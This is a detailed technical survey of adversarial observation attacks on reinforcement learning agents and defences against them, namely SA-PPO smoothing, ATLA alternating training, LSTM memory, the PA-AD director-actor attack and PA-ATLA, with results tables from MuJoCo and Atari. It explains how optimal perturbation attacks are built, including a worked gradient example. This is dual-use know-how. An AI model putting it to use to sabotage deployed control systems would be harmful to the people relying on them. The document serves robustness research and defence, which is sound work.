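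Scores vary widely between episodes, which could explain the gap between SA-PPO and ATLA on Hopper, but not on Walker2d. An average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about a seventh of the standard deviation. On Hopper, the difference between the two agents has a standard error of about 112, which is more than the gap of 100, so the result is effectively a tie. On Walker2d, SA-PPO leads by 695, with a standard error of about 206, although a different pair of training runs might give another answer. SA-PPO also does better on Walker2d under each of the six attacks separately. On Hopper, ATLA is ahead only under RS, where it scores 2,329 against 1,130.

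"Competitive" is a reasonable description of ATLA's results on HalfCheetah. SA-PPO's agent is robust but slow, with a natural reward of 3,632. ATLA's agent scores between 4,167 and 5,388 under random noise, the critic-based attack, MAD and Snooping, so it does better under any of these than SA-PPO's agent does with no attack. Only RS and SA-RL bring it below SA-PPO. Someone who expected noisy sensors but no determined attacker would probably choose the ATLA agent.

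ATLA's clear failure is on Ant, where its agent no longer runs backwards under SA-RL, as the plain PPO agent does, but makes almost no progress. Zhang and colleagues suggest that with 111 numbers in the observation, smoothing the network matters more than training against an attacker. The results under MAD, which mainly tests how sensitive the network is, support this. MAD reduces the plain PPO agent's score to 1,759 and the ATLA agent's to 1,891, while SA-PPO's agent keeps 4,662. Alternation therefore seems to have left the Ant network about as sensitive as before. On HalfCheetah, where the observation has 17 numbers, ATLA raised the score under MAD from 1,836 to 4,623.

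A weak training attacker could be part of the explanation. On Ant, the attacker had to learn 111 outputs with one update per round and the lowest learning rate of the four robots. The 2021 results can't separate the effect of a weak attacker from the effect of the network's sensitivity.

All these figures date from January 2021, and later tests were harsher. In 2026, Andam and colleagues found that memoryless ATLA scored lower than the smoothness penalty on all three robots they compared. On HalfCheetah, it scored 343, compared with 3,796 for the penalty.

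### Can more smoothing replace the attacker?

In the Hopper test described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found no penalty weight $\kappa$ at which SA-PPO matched their own agents.

This is evidence that smoothing has a limit, but not that alternation alone can exceed it. The SA-PPO agent in the table, with $\kappa = 0.03$, scores 1,076 on Hopper, against 976 for memoryless ATLA. The ATLA agents that SA-PPO failed to match must therefore be the recurrent ones, which scored 1,224 without a smoothness penalty and 1,772 with one. Those agents had a memory as well as an attacker to train against, and the Hopper test doesn't separate the effects of the two.

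## What do memory and smoothing add?

An ATLA agent faces a POMDP when the attacker is frozen, and the best policy for a POMDP generally needs memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave some of their 2021 agents a recurrent network.

### The agent's problem against a frozen attacker

Zhang and colleagues prove that with any fixed, memoryless attacker $\nu$, the SA-MDP is equivalent to a POMDP $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \Omega, O, R, p, \gamma)$. The POMDP has the same states, actions, rewards, transitions and discount as the SA-MDP. $\Omega$ contains every observation the attacker might send, and $O(\hat s|s) = \nu(\hat s|s)$ is the probability that it sends $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$. To the agent, the attacker is therefore the same as a faulty sensor whose errors depend on the true state.

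In a POMDP, the agent loses nothing by basing its actions on its belief $b_t(s)$, the probability of each true state given all its observations and actions so far. After action $a_t$ and a new observation $\hat s_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; \nu(\hat s_{t+1}|s')\,\sum_s p(s'|s,a_t)\,b_t(s).$$

The sum predicts where the last action led. The factor in front gives more weight to states in which the attacker is likely to send this observation. Suppose an agent in the gridworld knows its cell and moves right. If moves always succeed, the sum places it in the next cell, whatever the attacker reports. A memoryless agent has no earlier belief, so it must rely on the attacker's report alone.

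An agent in training can't do this calculation exactly, because $\nu$ is unknown and changes every round. It also needs a policy that works well against every attacker within the budget, which is harder than solving any single POMDP. There may be no single policy that is best from every state, but *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) cites a 2023 proof that a best policy exists if the distribution of starting states is known and the goal is to maximize average return over those states.

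### The eight-state controller

The gridworld's POMDP is small enough for SARSOP, an existing solver. Zhang and colleagues ran SARSOP against the attacker that had kept their lookup-table agent hitting a trap. It produced a finite-state controller with eight internal states. Each internal state specifies an action, and the next observation determines which internal state follows. These three bits of memory are enough to earn a nearly perfect reward under the same attack.

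The example favours memory because the agent always starts in the same cell. If moves always succeed, it could reach the target by memorising a route and ignoring the reports. A running robot can't do this because small errors build up and it would fall without its sensors.

### Training an agent with memory

For the MuJoCo robots, which are far too complex for a solver like SARSOP, Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next and learns what to store in it and what to erase. PPO needs little change. The policy now depends on the history $h_t = (\hat s_0, a_0, \hat s_1, a_1, \ldots, \hat s_t)$, so the probability ratio becomes

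$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|h_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t|h_t)},$$

and a second LSTM estimates the advantage from the same history. The clipping works as before.

The LSTM learns what to store from gradients that trace how an early observation affected a later action. Training carries these gradients back through at most 100 past steps. A Hopper step lasts 8 milliseconds, so 100 steps cover 0.8 seconds, while an episode can last 1,000 steps. The LSTM can retain information for more than 100 steps, but the gradients do not directly train it to do so.

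The network has one LSTM layer of 64 units between an input layer and an output layer. Zhang and colleagues describe an input for the observation but none for past actions, although the history in their theory includes both. If the network receives only observations, it can still compute the centre of each past action distribution, but not the random part of the action sampled from it.

Memory also makes the smoothness penalty harder to compute. Convex relaxation takes a lot of computation for an LSTM, so Zhang and colleagues used two steps of SGLD to search for the worst nearby observation. The SGLD error that Andam and colleagues found in the original code probably affected the recurrent agents trained with this penalty. Andam and colleagues do not report how much difference the error makes.

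### What each addition contributed

The 2021 study covers six of the eight possible combinations of memory, alternation and the smoothness penalty. The table gives the reward for each under its worst attack. SA-PPO is the row with only the penalty.

| Memory | Alternation | Penalty | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
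| no | no | yes | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| no | yes | no | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| no | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| yes | no | no | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| yes | no | yes | – | – | – | – |
| yes | yes | no | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| yes | yes | yes | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Memory alone does not protect the agent. Without alternation, the LSTM agents score about as badly as plain PPO, and on Ant and HalfCheetah they still run backwards under attack. Memory looks much more useful under weaker attacks. On HalfCheetah, it raises the score from 1,836 to 4,768 under MAD and from 489 to 2,899 under RS, but the LSTM agent falls to −886 under SA-RL. The difference may arise because MAD picks each false observation for its effect on the next action and doesn't plan for its later effect on the agent's memory.

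Alternation helps the LSTM agents on all four robots, with gains ranging from 440 points on Hopper to 3,371 on HalfCheetah. On the three smaller robots, the agents trained with an attacker also had more training steps. On Ant, agents trained with and without an attacker both had 10 million steps, and alternation still added 1,229 points.

Once the agent trains against an attacker, memory does seem to help. It raises the worst-attack reward by 1,006 points on Walker2d, 683 on Ant and 248 on Hopper. The 315-point gain on HalfCheetah is within the variation between episodes. Memory also recovers much of the natural reward that memoryless ATLA lost. On Ant, natural reward is 5,612, almost the same as plain PPO's 5,687, and on Hopper it is higher than plain PPO's. It is still 12% lower on Walker2d and 19% lower on HalfCheetah. The POMDP result suggests that this recovery happens because an agent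 with memory can check a suspicious observation against earlier ones, so it need not act cautiously every time it receives one.

The effect of adding the penalty to recurrent ATLA varies widely by robot. It changes the score by only 20 points on Walker2d, but adds 548 on Hopper, 2,321 on HalfCheetah and 3,049 on Ant. Most of the robustness on Ant comes with the penalty, and an agent trained with the penalty but without memory or alternation also scores 2,511 there. On HalfCheetah, the full combination scores far higher than any single component, and its agent scores more under the worst attack than SA-PPO's agent does with no attack.

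In their paper on smoothness bounds, Andam and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why smoothing combines well with other defences. They write $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ for the agent's behaviour under its worst attacker and $d^\pi$ for the distribution of states that the agent visits without an attack, and prove that

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi^{\text{wc}}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{wc}})[s]\big],$$

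with $\alpha = 2\gamma \max|A^\pi|/(1-\gamma)^2$. The first term measures how costly the actions are that the attacker induces, and the second measures how far it can change the agent's choice of action. The smoothness penalty reduces the second term. Training against an attacker could reduce the first, because the agent learns to avoid situations in which a wrong action is disastrous.

Andam and colleagues derived the bound to explain combinations of different penalties, though they note that adding the smoothness penalty to attack-based training also consistently improves robustness. Like the earlier smoothness bound, this one has too large a constant to guarantee much. It also assumes an agent without memory. With an LSTM, a false observation can also affect later actions, so limiting the agent's response to the current observation does not limit the total effect.

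### Attackers need memory too

Let $z$ be the agent's memory before it receives an observation, and let $z' = f(z,\hat s)$ be its memory afterwards. The agent chooses its action from $\pi(a|z')$, so the attacker's transition probabilities become

$$\hat p(s',z'|s,z,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a|z')\,p(s'|s,a), \qquad z' = f(z,\hat s).$$

When the agent has a memory $z$, the attacker's problem is still an MDP, but its state is the pair $(s,z)$. An attacker that sees $s$ but not $z$ faces a POMDP. The attacker can also send false observations that change the agent's memory and cause a mistake later.

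Zhang and colleagues used LSTM attackers against their LSTM agents. Such an attacker can learn to estimate the agent's memory from the course of the episode. The attacker could instead receive that memory as an input, which for a 64-unit LSTM adds 128 numbers (two vectors of 64). The attacker's problem would then be an MDP again, but the attacker would need access to the agent's internal state, which SA-RL does not otherwise require. A recurrent attacker also complicates the agent's problem, because the POMDP's hidden state then has to include the attacker's memory.

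The learned attackers may have been further from optimal against recurrent agents. Four of the five agents that RS damaged more than SA-RL did were recurrent, including all three on Walker2d, although only 12 of the 28 agents in the study were recurrent. The sample is small, but the recurrent rows in the table seem to overstate robustness more than the memoryless rows do. Part of memory's apparent benefit could come from making the agent harder to attack with PPO rather than from improving its worst case. Sun and colleagues later reduced the fully combined Ant agent's reward to 220 with PA-AD, although their proof that PA-AD can find the optimal attack covers only memoryless agents.

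In the notes published with the 2021 code, Zhang and colleagues list higher scores under the "strongest attack" for the combined agents on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Those scores come from SA-RL, whereas the lower figures in the table come from RS.

### The missing comparison

The most important empty row in the table is the LSTM with the penalty but no alternation. On Ant, the full combination scores 1,254 points more than SA-PPO, and this difference could come from memory, alternation or both. If an LSTM agent with the penalty could reach 3,765 without alternation, there would be no reason to train an attacker for Ant. Testing the other missing combination, memoryless ATLA with the penalty, would show whether memory still helps when the other two components are present. Neither combination is among the six settings in the released code, and no later study appears to have tested the first.

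*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) contains the nearest later ablation. It proposes WocaR-RL, which estimates the worst-case value of each action instead of training an attacker. Removing the smoothness penalty from WocaR-RL made its Hopper agent less robust, although the agent still did better than the ATLA agents in the comparison. This is further evidence that the penalty helps, but the ablation did not vary memory.

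Most recent work leaves memory out. In their large 2026 comparison, Andam and colleagues gave every agent the same memoryless network and added no smoothness penalty to ATLA, to isolate the contribution of each method. Their low scores for ATLA are therefore not evidence of how it would perform with both memory and the penalty. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines attacked observations with the penalty, but it computes the attacks from gradients on a frozen copy of an earlier policy. When the attacks instead tracked the agent's policy as it learned, that policy became almost deterministic within a few iterations. The defence in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2026) still has the agent act on the current observation alone.

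The main exception is the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, which includes an ATLA agent with both an LSTM and the penalty. They give the agent a 100-step history so that it can recognise a persistent disturbance from context. In a comparison on Hopper, it scored best of all the online methods on both disturbed observations and disturbed actions. Because the agent has both memory and the penalty, it is unclear from this result how much each contributed.

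The test was also much easier than the one in 2021. Its five observation disturbances were three kinds of random noise and two MAD attacks, with no learned attacker. Chen and colleagues say their MAD attack requires a policy without recurrence, so it is unclear how they applied it to the LSTM agent. Transformers, which can also use past observations, seem to have been tested even less in alternating training.

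## How does an attacker that chooses actions instead of perturbations work?

An SA-RL attacker often has to choose far more numbers than the agent it attacks. On Ant, it chooses 111 numbers per step, while the agent outputs eight torques. An Atari agent usually receives four stacked frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so the attacker would have to choose 28,224 numbers to influence a choice between at most 18 moves. In Sun and colleagues' PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), a learning program instead chooses how the agent's action should change, and a gradient calculation then finds a false observation that produces the change.

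### Attacks as changes to the policy

When the attacker reports $\nu(s)$ in state $s$, the agent behaves exactly as if it had seen the true state but followed a different policy:

$$(\pi\circ\nu)(a|s) = \pi(a|\nu(s)).$$

The attacker can therefore produce any policy in the set

$$\mathcal{B}(\pi) = \{\pi\circ\nu : \nu(s)\in B(s)\ \text{for every } s\},$$

and its task is to find the one with the lowest return. Attacks on actions also replace the agent's policy with another, so Sun and colleagues expect their method to work for those too, but they tested it only on observations.

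This view separates two problems that SA-RL has to solve together: how a false observation changes the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's network, and how the changed policy affects the return, which depends only on the environment. An attacker that has the network can solve the first with gradients and needs trial and error only for the second.

$\mathcal{B}(\pi)$ is very hard to compute because it depends on how the network responds to every permitted observation in every state. Sun and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a theorem about the boundary of $\mathcal{B}(\pi)$.

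### Why searching the boundary is enough

If an agent has three possible actions, its action probabilities in a given state are a point in a triangle. The attacker can move this point anywhere within some region of the triangle. On a ray drawn from the agent's own point in any direction, the last point the attacker can reach belongs to the outermost boundary. Formally, a reachable policy $\pi'$ is on this boundary if there is no state $s$ and no $\theta > 0$ for which another reachable policy $\pi''$ satisfies

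$$\pi''(\cdot|s) = \pi'(\cdot|s) + \theta\,\big(\pi'(\cdot|s) - \pi(\cdot|s)\big).$$

The theorem is that the boundary always contains an optimal attack.

The proof uses a result that Dadashi and colleagues published in 2019. Suppose a policy changes in only one state $s$, moving in a straight line from one set of action probabilities to another. Then the values of all states rise together, fall together or stay constant along the whole line. To see why, follow the agent from $s$ until it next returns there. Let $r$ be the discounted reward it expects to collect on the way, and let $k < 1$ be the expected discount by the time it returns. Both are averages over the agent's first action, so they change linearly along the line. Since $V(s) = r + kV(s)$,

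$$V(s) = \frac{r}{1-k}.$$

A ratio of two linear functions is monotonic if its denominator stays positive. The value of any other state is a fixed amount plus a non-negative multiple of $V(s)$, so it either moves in the same direction as $V(s)$ or doesn't change.

If an optimal attack is not on the boundary, then in some state the attacker could push the agent's probabilities further along the same ray. Reporting that state truthfully would give a return at least as high as the attack does, because the attack is optimal. Pushing further must therefore lower the return or leave it the same. The return can't go below the optimum, so it stays the same, and the attacker can move out to the boundary in this state and every other without raising it.

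The theorem doesn't identify which direction lowers the agent's return most. MAD also pushes the policy as far as it can, but the furthest point may lie in a fairly harmless direction. Sun and colleagues illustrated this in a problem with two states and three actions, where each attack could change the agent's action probabilities in one state by up to 0.2. PA-AD and the older attacks all ended on the boundary of the allowed changes, but only PA-AD found the point with the lowest return.

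### The director and the actor

PA-AD has two parts. The director is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the agent. The actor is an optimisation routine that finds the false observation. It does not learn, and it is unrelated to the policy network that reinforcement learning papers often call an actor. Each step goes as follows:

1. The director reads the true state $s$ and samples a direction or target action, $d$.
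2. The actor uses the agent's network to compute a false observation $\hat s = g(d,s)$ within the budget.
3. The agent acts on $\hat s$, and the program stores $(s, d, -r, s')$ to update the director, as in SA-RL.

The director's problem is an MDP with the same transition and reward formulas as SA-RL's, except that $g(d,s)$ replaces the freely chosen $\hat s$.

The form of $g$ depends on the agent. If the agent chooses at random among a finite number of actions, $d$ has one entry between −1 and 1 for each action. The entries sum to zero, because the agent's probabilities must still sum to one after the change. Writing $\Delta = \pi(\cdot|\hat s) - \pi(\cdot|s)$ for the change in probabilities, the actor solves

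$$g(d,s) = \arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} \|\Delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta^\top d = \|\Delta\|\,\|d\|.$$

The constraint makes the change point exactly along $d$, and the maximum carries it out to the boundary.

Some agents always take their highest-scoring action. For these the director names a target action $d$, and the actor tries to give it the largest possible lead over the others:

$$g(d,s) = \arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} \Big[\pi(d|\hat s) - \max_{a\neq d}\pi(a|\hat s)\Big].$$

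If the lead is positive, the agent takes the target action.

For a robot with continuous actions, the target is a list of torques, and the actor gets as close to it as it can:

$$g(d,s) = \arg\min_{\hat s\in B(s)} \|\pi(\hat s) - d\|.$$

Here $\pi(\hat s)$ is the agent's action or, if the agent samples its actions from a bell curve, the centre of that curve. Sun and colleagues also give a version that controls the curve's spread by minimising the KL divergence from the agent's distribution to a bell curve of chosen width centred on the target.

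### An illustrative actor step

In a made-up example, an agent observes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and outputs the single action $2x - y$. Its true observation is (0.5, 0.2), so without an attack its action is 0.8. The budget is 0.1 and the director's target is −1.

The squared distance to the target is $(2x - y + 1)^2$, and its gradient at the true observation is (7.2, −3.6). To reduce the distance, the actor must lower $x$ and raise $y$. It changes each by the full budget and reports (0.4, 0.3), which lowers the action from 0.8 to 0.5.

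No permitted observation makes the agent choose an action below 0.5, so the attacker could not make it choose −1. A target of −5 would have produced the same false observation. The director can therefore set a target without information about how far the attacker can shift the agent's action.

A single full-sized step can overshoot a nearby target. If the target action were 0.9, the observation (0.55, 0.2) would produce it exactly. The full step instead moves the observation to (0.6, 0.1), which produces an action of 1.1. This is further from the target than 0.8, the agent's action without the attack.

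### The optimality theorem and the working attack

Sun and colleagues prove that, for any finite MDP, fixed memoryless agent and budget, an optimal director and an exact actor together form an optimal attacker. If the agent's actions are random, this follows from the boundary theorem because some optimal attack lies on the boundary, every boundary point is the furthest in some direction, and the director can choose any direction.

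If the agent is deterministic, the boundary theorem isn't needed, because the director can choose the action that an optimal attacker would cause. Some permitted observation causes that action, so the actor will find one that does. The same holds for continuous actions, since the actor can bring the distance to a reachable target down to zero.

The working attack only approximates this. For agents with random actions, few observations change the probabilities in exactly the chosen direction. Sun and colleagues therefore relax the constraint and have the actor maximise

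$$J(\hat s) = \|\Delta\| + \lambda\,\mathrm{cos}(\Delta, d),$$

where the second term is the cosine of the angle between the actual change and the chosen direction. The actor can then accept a somewhat wrong direction in return for a larger change. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 by default. Values from 0.2 to 5 made little difference on Ant, where the agent's reward under attack stayed between −2,239 and −2,597.

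The actor also takes only one gradient step, $\hat s = s + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J)$, which can miss the best observation when the network is strongly curved. The gradient is undefined at $\hat s = s$ because there is no angle to measure until something changes. The calculation therefore has to start from a slightly displaced point, which the published pseudocode does not specify.

Finally, the director may not learn its best policy. Sun and colleagues expect this to matter more than the actor's approximations, because exploration is the main difficulty in a large MDP. SA-RL has an exact formulation but a larger problem to explore, so it could end up further from the optimum.

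The formula used in the robot experiments is also in some doubt. Sun and colleagues describe the attack as minimising the distance to a target action, but Andam and colleagues, who re-implemented it in 2026, report that the original attack maximised the distance-plus-cosine objective intended for discrete actions. Sun and colleagues' own tests of $\lambda$ on Ant and Walker2d support this, since $\lambda$ does not appear in the target-distance formula.

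If so, the director chose a direction for the torques, and the actor pushed them as far in that direction as it could. The optimality theorem does not cover this version. The boundary theorem is about probabilities, and a robot's return need not keep falling as a torque moves further in one direction, so the most damaging torque could lie short of the boundary.

### Attacks on undefended robots

Sun and colleagues tested PA-AD on the plain PPO agents from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, using the same budgets. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes.

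| Robot | No attack | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,410 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD does more damage than SA-RL on three of the four robots. The largest difference is on Ant, where the director chooses eight numbers instead of 111. PA-AD's advantage can't come from more attempts, because Sun and colleagues reported the best of 50 PA-AD attackers, while Zhang and colleagues reported the best of at least 100 SA-RL attackers per agent.

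On HalfCheetah, SA-RL is stronger by 304 points. The standard error of that difference is about 53, so variation between episodes probably doesn't explain it. PA-AD therefore did not find the optimum on HalfCheetah. The size of the problem doesn't explain the exception, since HalfCheetah and Walker2d both have 17 observation numbers and six torques.

PA-AD's advantage looks weaker in later work on defended agents. Two 2026 studies by Andam and colleagues cover 33 different agents on the three smaller robots, and PA-AD was the most damaging of the three learned attacks on only four of those agents. Neither study's main results include Ant, where PA-AD had gained the most. The studies' version of PA-AD also used the target-distance formula, so it may differ from the attack in the table.

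### Attacks on Atari agents

The difference between the two attackers is much clearer when the agent's observations are images. Sun and colleagues attacked Atari agents of two kinds. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the value of each move and take the best, while advantage actor-critic (A2C) agents learn a policy directly. SA-RL and PA-AD each trained for 5 million frames against DQN and 10 million against A2C. The table shows five of the 13 combinations of game and agent, with scores averaged over 1,000 episodes. "Best myopic attack" is the strongest of the attacks that don't plan ahead.

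| Game and agent | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Best myopic attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing, DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Breakout, A2C | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 74 | 353 | 44 |

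SA-RL does about as little damage as random noise, so it has learned almost nothing useful. PA-AD gives the lowest average score in all 13 cases, and on Pong and RoadRunner it reduces the agent to the lowest possible score. Its lead over the myopic attacks is sometimes negligible, as on Seaquest with DQN, where the gap is well within the variation between episodes.

The DQN budgets range from a twentieth to a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004. Rounding the image back to whole grey levels would erase such small changes, so the attacker must be able to alter the numbers after the program has converted the image.

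Such small changes are enough partly because it is easy to make a DQN agent take a chosen action. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues picked random target outputs for a Pong agent and for an image classifier with a similar network. With a budget of 0.005 and 100 gradient steps, they reached the target every time with the Pong agent but only 15% of the time with the classifier. They attribute the difference to training, since a classifier learns to score the correct label well above the others, while a DQN agent only has to predict the value of each move, and those values may be nearly equal. When the actor almost always succeeds, the director effectively chooses the agent's moves, and it chooses them to make the agent lose.

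PA-AD can also help when the observation is small. In MountainCar, the observation has only two numbers and the minimum score is −200. Against a DQN agent, SA-RL reduced the score to −128 and PA-AD reduced it to −199.45 in the same number of training steps. The attacker's reward rarely changes in this game, and Sun and colleagues suggest that PA-AD does better because it has less to explore, since it tries only strong perturbations. On CartPole, where the observation has four numbers, PA-AD reached the same result as SA-RL but sooner.

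### A head start, at the price of access

PA-AD does damage even before its director is trained. An untrained director picks directions more or less at random, but the actor still pushes the agent's policy as far as it can in each one, which Sun and colleagues compare to MAD. An untrained SA-RL attacker is closer to random noise, which does much less harm. In learning curves averaged over ten runs on Ant, PA-AD started with a much stronger attack than SA-RL and improved faster.

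Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs access to the agent's network, because the actor computes gradients through it. Sun and colleagues argue that this matters little for defence, since anyone testing or training their own agent has its weights. ATLA also had this access, but its SA-RL attacker did not use it.

An attacker without access to the agent's network could train a substitute agent, compute false observations against the substitute, and show them to the real agent. Sun and colleagues suggested this but did not test it, and their optimality theorem would not apply. *SEBA* (2025) proposes an attack that does not need the agent's network. It targets agents that choose continuous actions from images, on which PA-AD had not been tested.

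PA-AD is also a poor choice when the agent's actions have many more dimensions than its observations, because the director then has to choose more numbers than an attacker that changes the observation directly. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that plan from images, uses the name "PA-AD" for an attacker whose network outputs the change to the observation directly. That is essentially SA-RL, so results reported as PA-AD in later papers may be weak evidence about the director and actor.

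### PA-ATLA

PA-ATLA is ATLA with a PA-AD attacker, so the program trains the agent and the director in turn.

In ATLA, a frozen attacker keeps giving the same distribution of false observations for each true state. In PA-ATLA, the actor uses the agent's current weights, so a frozen attacker's false observations change as soon as the agent does, even if the director's choices stay the same. This should help the attacker keep up with the agent between its own updates. The agent also faces an attack similar to MAD from the first round, whereas an ATLA agent at first faces little more than noise.

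Sun and colleagues trained PA-ATLA agents on the four robots as well as on Atari. Their Atari test used A2C agents on BankHeist, where the player robs banks while avoiding police cars. They compared PA-ATLA with an undefended agent, SA-A2C, which uses the smoothness penalty, and two agents trained on myopic attacks, one on MAD and the other on an attack that made the agent's preferred action less likely. The table gives scores with no attack and under PA-AD, which was the most damaging attack on every agent.

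| Training | No attack | PA-AD, budget 1/255 | PA-AD, budget 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A2C | 1,228 | 436 | 284 |
| Trained on preferred-action attack | 948 | 704 | 521 |
| Trained on MAD | 743 | 529 | 403 |
| SA-A2C | 1,029 | 836 | 644 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,076 | 862 | 757 |

PA-ATLA scores highest under PA-AD at both budgets, but without an attack it scores 12% below plain A2C. At the smaller budget it leads SA-A2C by only 26 points, with a standard error of about 18, so it is unclear which does better. At the larger budget it leads by 113 points, with a standard error of about 29. These errors measure variation between episodes of the same agents, so another pair of training runs could give a different gap.

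Sun and colleagues state that PA-ATLA outperforms the other robust agents under all the attacks, but their table shows small exceptions. At a budget of 1/255, SA-A2C scores 1,067 under the SA-RL attack, while PA-ATLA scores 1,045. Plain A2C also beats PA-ATLA at that budget under every attack except PA-AD. Without PA-AD, the tests would have given no reason to defend the agent against attacks of this size.

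The comparison has no ATLA agent trained with SA-RL, so it can't show how much PA-ATLA gains from its stronger attacker and how much from alternation. ATLA would probably have done poorly, since SA-RL only reduced the plain agent's score to 1,132 at the smaller budget.

Smoothing can also work very well on this game under easier conditions. SA-DQN, a DQN agent trained with a smoothness penalty, scored 1,237 both without an attack and under PA-AD at a budget of 1/255. For more than 98% of its decisions, a calculation on its network proves that no permitted change can alter the chosen move. This agent sees one frame instead of four and chooses among six moves instead of 18, which Sun and colleagues say makes robust training easier.

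## What does training the attacker cost, and can it be avoided?

ATLA and PA-ATLA train a second reinforcement learner alongside the agent, and it has to collect its own experience. When each gets one update per round, the program runs one batch of steps for the agent and another for the attacker. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* both put the number of samples at about twice that of ordinary training. In the 2021 experiments, the number was higher still for three of the four robots because the agents also trained for longer.

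### Counting the steps

Zhang and colleagues trained plain PPO for 2 million steps and ATLA for 5 million on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They trained both for 10 million steps on Ant. They don't state whether ATLA's totals include the attacker's steps. If the totals do include them, ATLA used two and a half times as many steps as plain PPO on the three smaller robots and the same number on Ant. If the totals cover only the agent's steps, and the attacker's batches are the same size, ATLA used about five times as many on the smaller robots and twice as many on Ant.

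ATLA seems to need the longer training. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent usually takes more steps to converge when it trains with an attacker. Their agents with memory and the smoothness penalty were still improving under RS after 40% of training, which is 2 million steps on the smaller robots. From that point to the end of training, the reward under RS rose from 631 to 2,244 on Hopper, from 1,744 to 3,239 on Walker2d and from 3,986 to 4,806 on HalfCheetah.

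Extra training steps alone do not produce this robustness. Zhang and colleagues report that training plain PPO for longer may slightly improve its natural reward but makes no difference under strong attacks.

Andam and colleagues trained every agent in their 2026 comparison for 2 million steps and counted the attacker's steps separately. Each ATLA agent therefore took 4 million steps in total, at least a million fewer than the 2021 agents on the same robots. In MuJoCo, a few million more steps take about an hour. On a physical robot, doubling the number of steps could be prohibitive.

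### More settings to tune

An attacker that learns with PPO has its own policy learning rate, critic learning rate and entropy bonus. Good values vary a lot between robots. For the 2021 memoryless agents, the attacker's policy learning rate was 0.001 on Hopper and 0.00001 on Ant. Zhang and colleagues kept the search small by trying attacker settings close to the agent's own.

Andam and colleagues tuned seven training settings for ATLA and four for the smoothness penalty. Each extra setting multiplies the number of combinations to try. The results may not transfer to other environments. Zhang, Chen and colleagues advise in *ATLA robust RL*, the notes published with their code, that a new environment typically needs its own range of attacker settings.

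### Why old data goes stale

ATLA and PA-ATLA have mostly used on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which discard each batch after using it. Off-policy algorithms, such as DQN and soft actor-critic (SAC), keep past steps in a buffer and reuse them many times, so they can often learn from far fewer steps.

An ordinary agent can reuse a stored step $(s, a, r, s')$ because the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ does not depend on its policy. The attacker's transition probabilities do depend on the agent's policy, so every update to the agent makes the attacker's old data less accurate. Suppose the attacker once made a Hopper fall by falsely reporting that it was leaning forward. The agent has since learned to ignore such readings, but the stored step still shows the report causing a fall. An attacker trained on such steps would keep sending the false report even though it no longer works.

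The agent's data has a similar problem, since the false observations in it came from earlier versions of the attacker. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that no earlier off-policy actor-critic method was known to handle this mutual dependence within the standard MDP framework.

### A faster attacker and a slower training run

PA-AD should take less computation to train than an SA-RL attacker because its director outputs fewer numbers. Sun and colleagues timed the training of both attackers against fixed agents on the same type of graphics card.

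| Robot | Attacker's steps | SA-RL, hours | PA-AD, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2 million | 1.92 | 1.46 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 million | 1.76 | 1.40 |
| Ant | 5 million | 4.88 | 3.76 |

PA-AD took 20% to 24% less time. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its smaller network, which saves more computation than the actor's single gradient step adds. Something else probably contributed too, because the saving was no larger on Ant (23%), where the attacker's output shrinks from 111 numbers to eight, than on Walker2d, where it shrinks only from 17 to six.

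Andam and colleagues found the opposite when they timed complete training runs on HalfCheetah. The times below are probably in hours, but only their ratios matter here.

| Training method | Total | Collecting data | Optimising networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1.18 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Smoothness penalty | 2.19 | 0.38 | 1.80 |
| WocaR-RL | 2.49 | 0.38 | 2.10 |
| ATLA | 2.53 | 0.77 | 1.73 |
| PA-ATLA | 4.57 | 2.83 | 1.73 |
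| Advis | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Advis, smaller batches | 1.67 | 0.41 | 1.25 |

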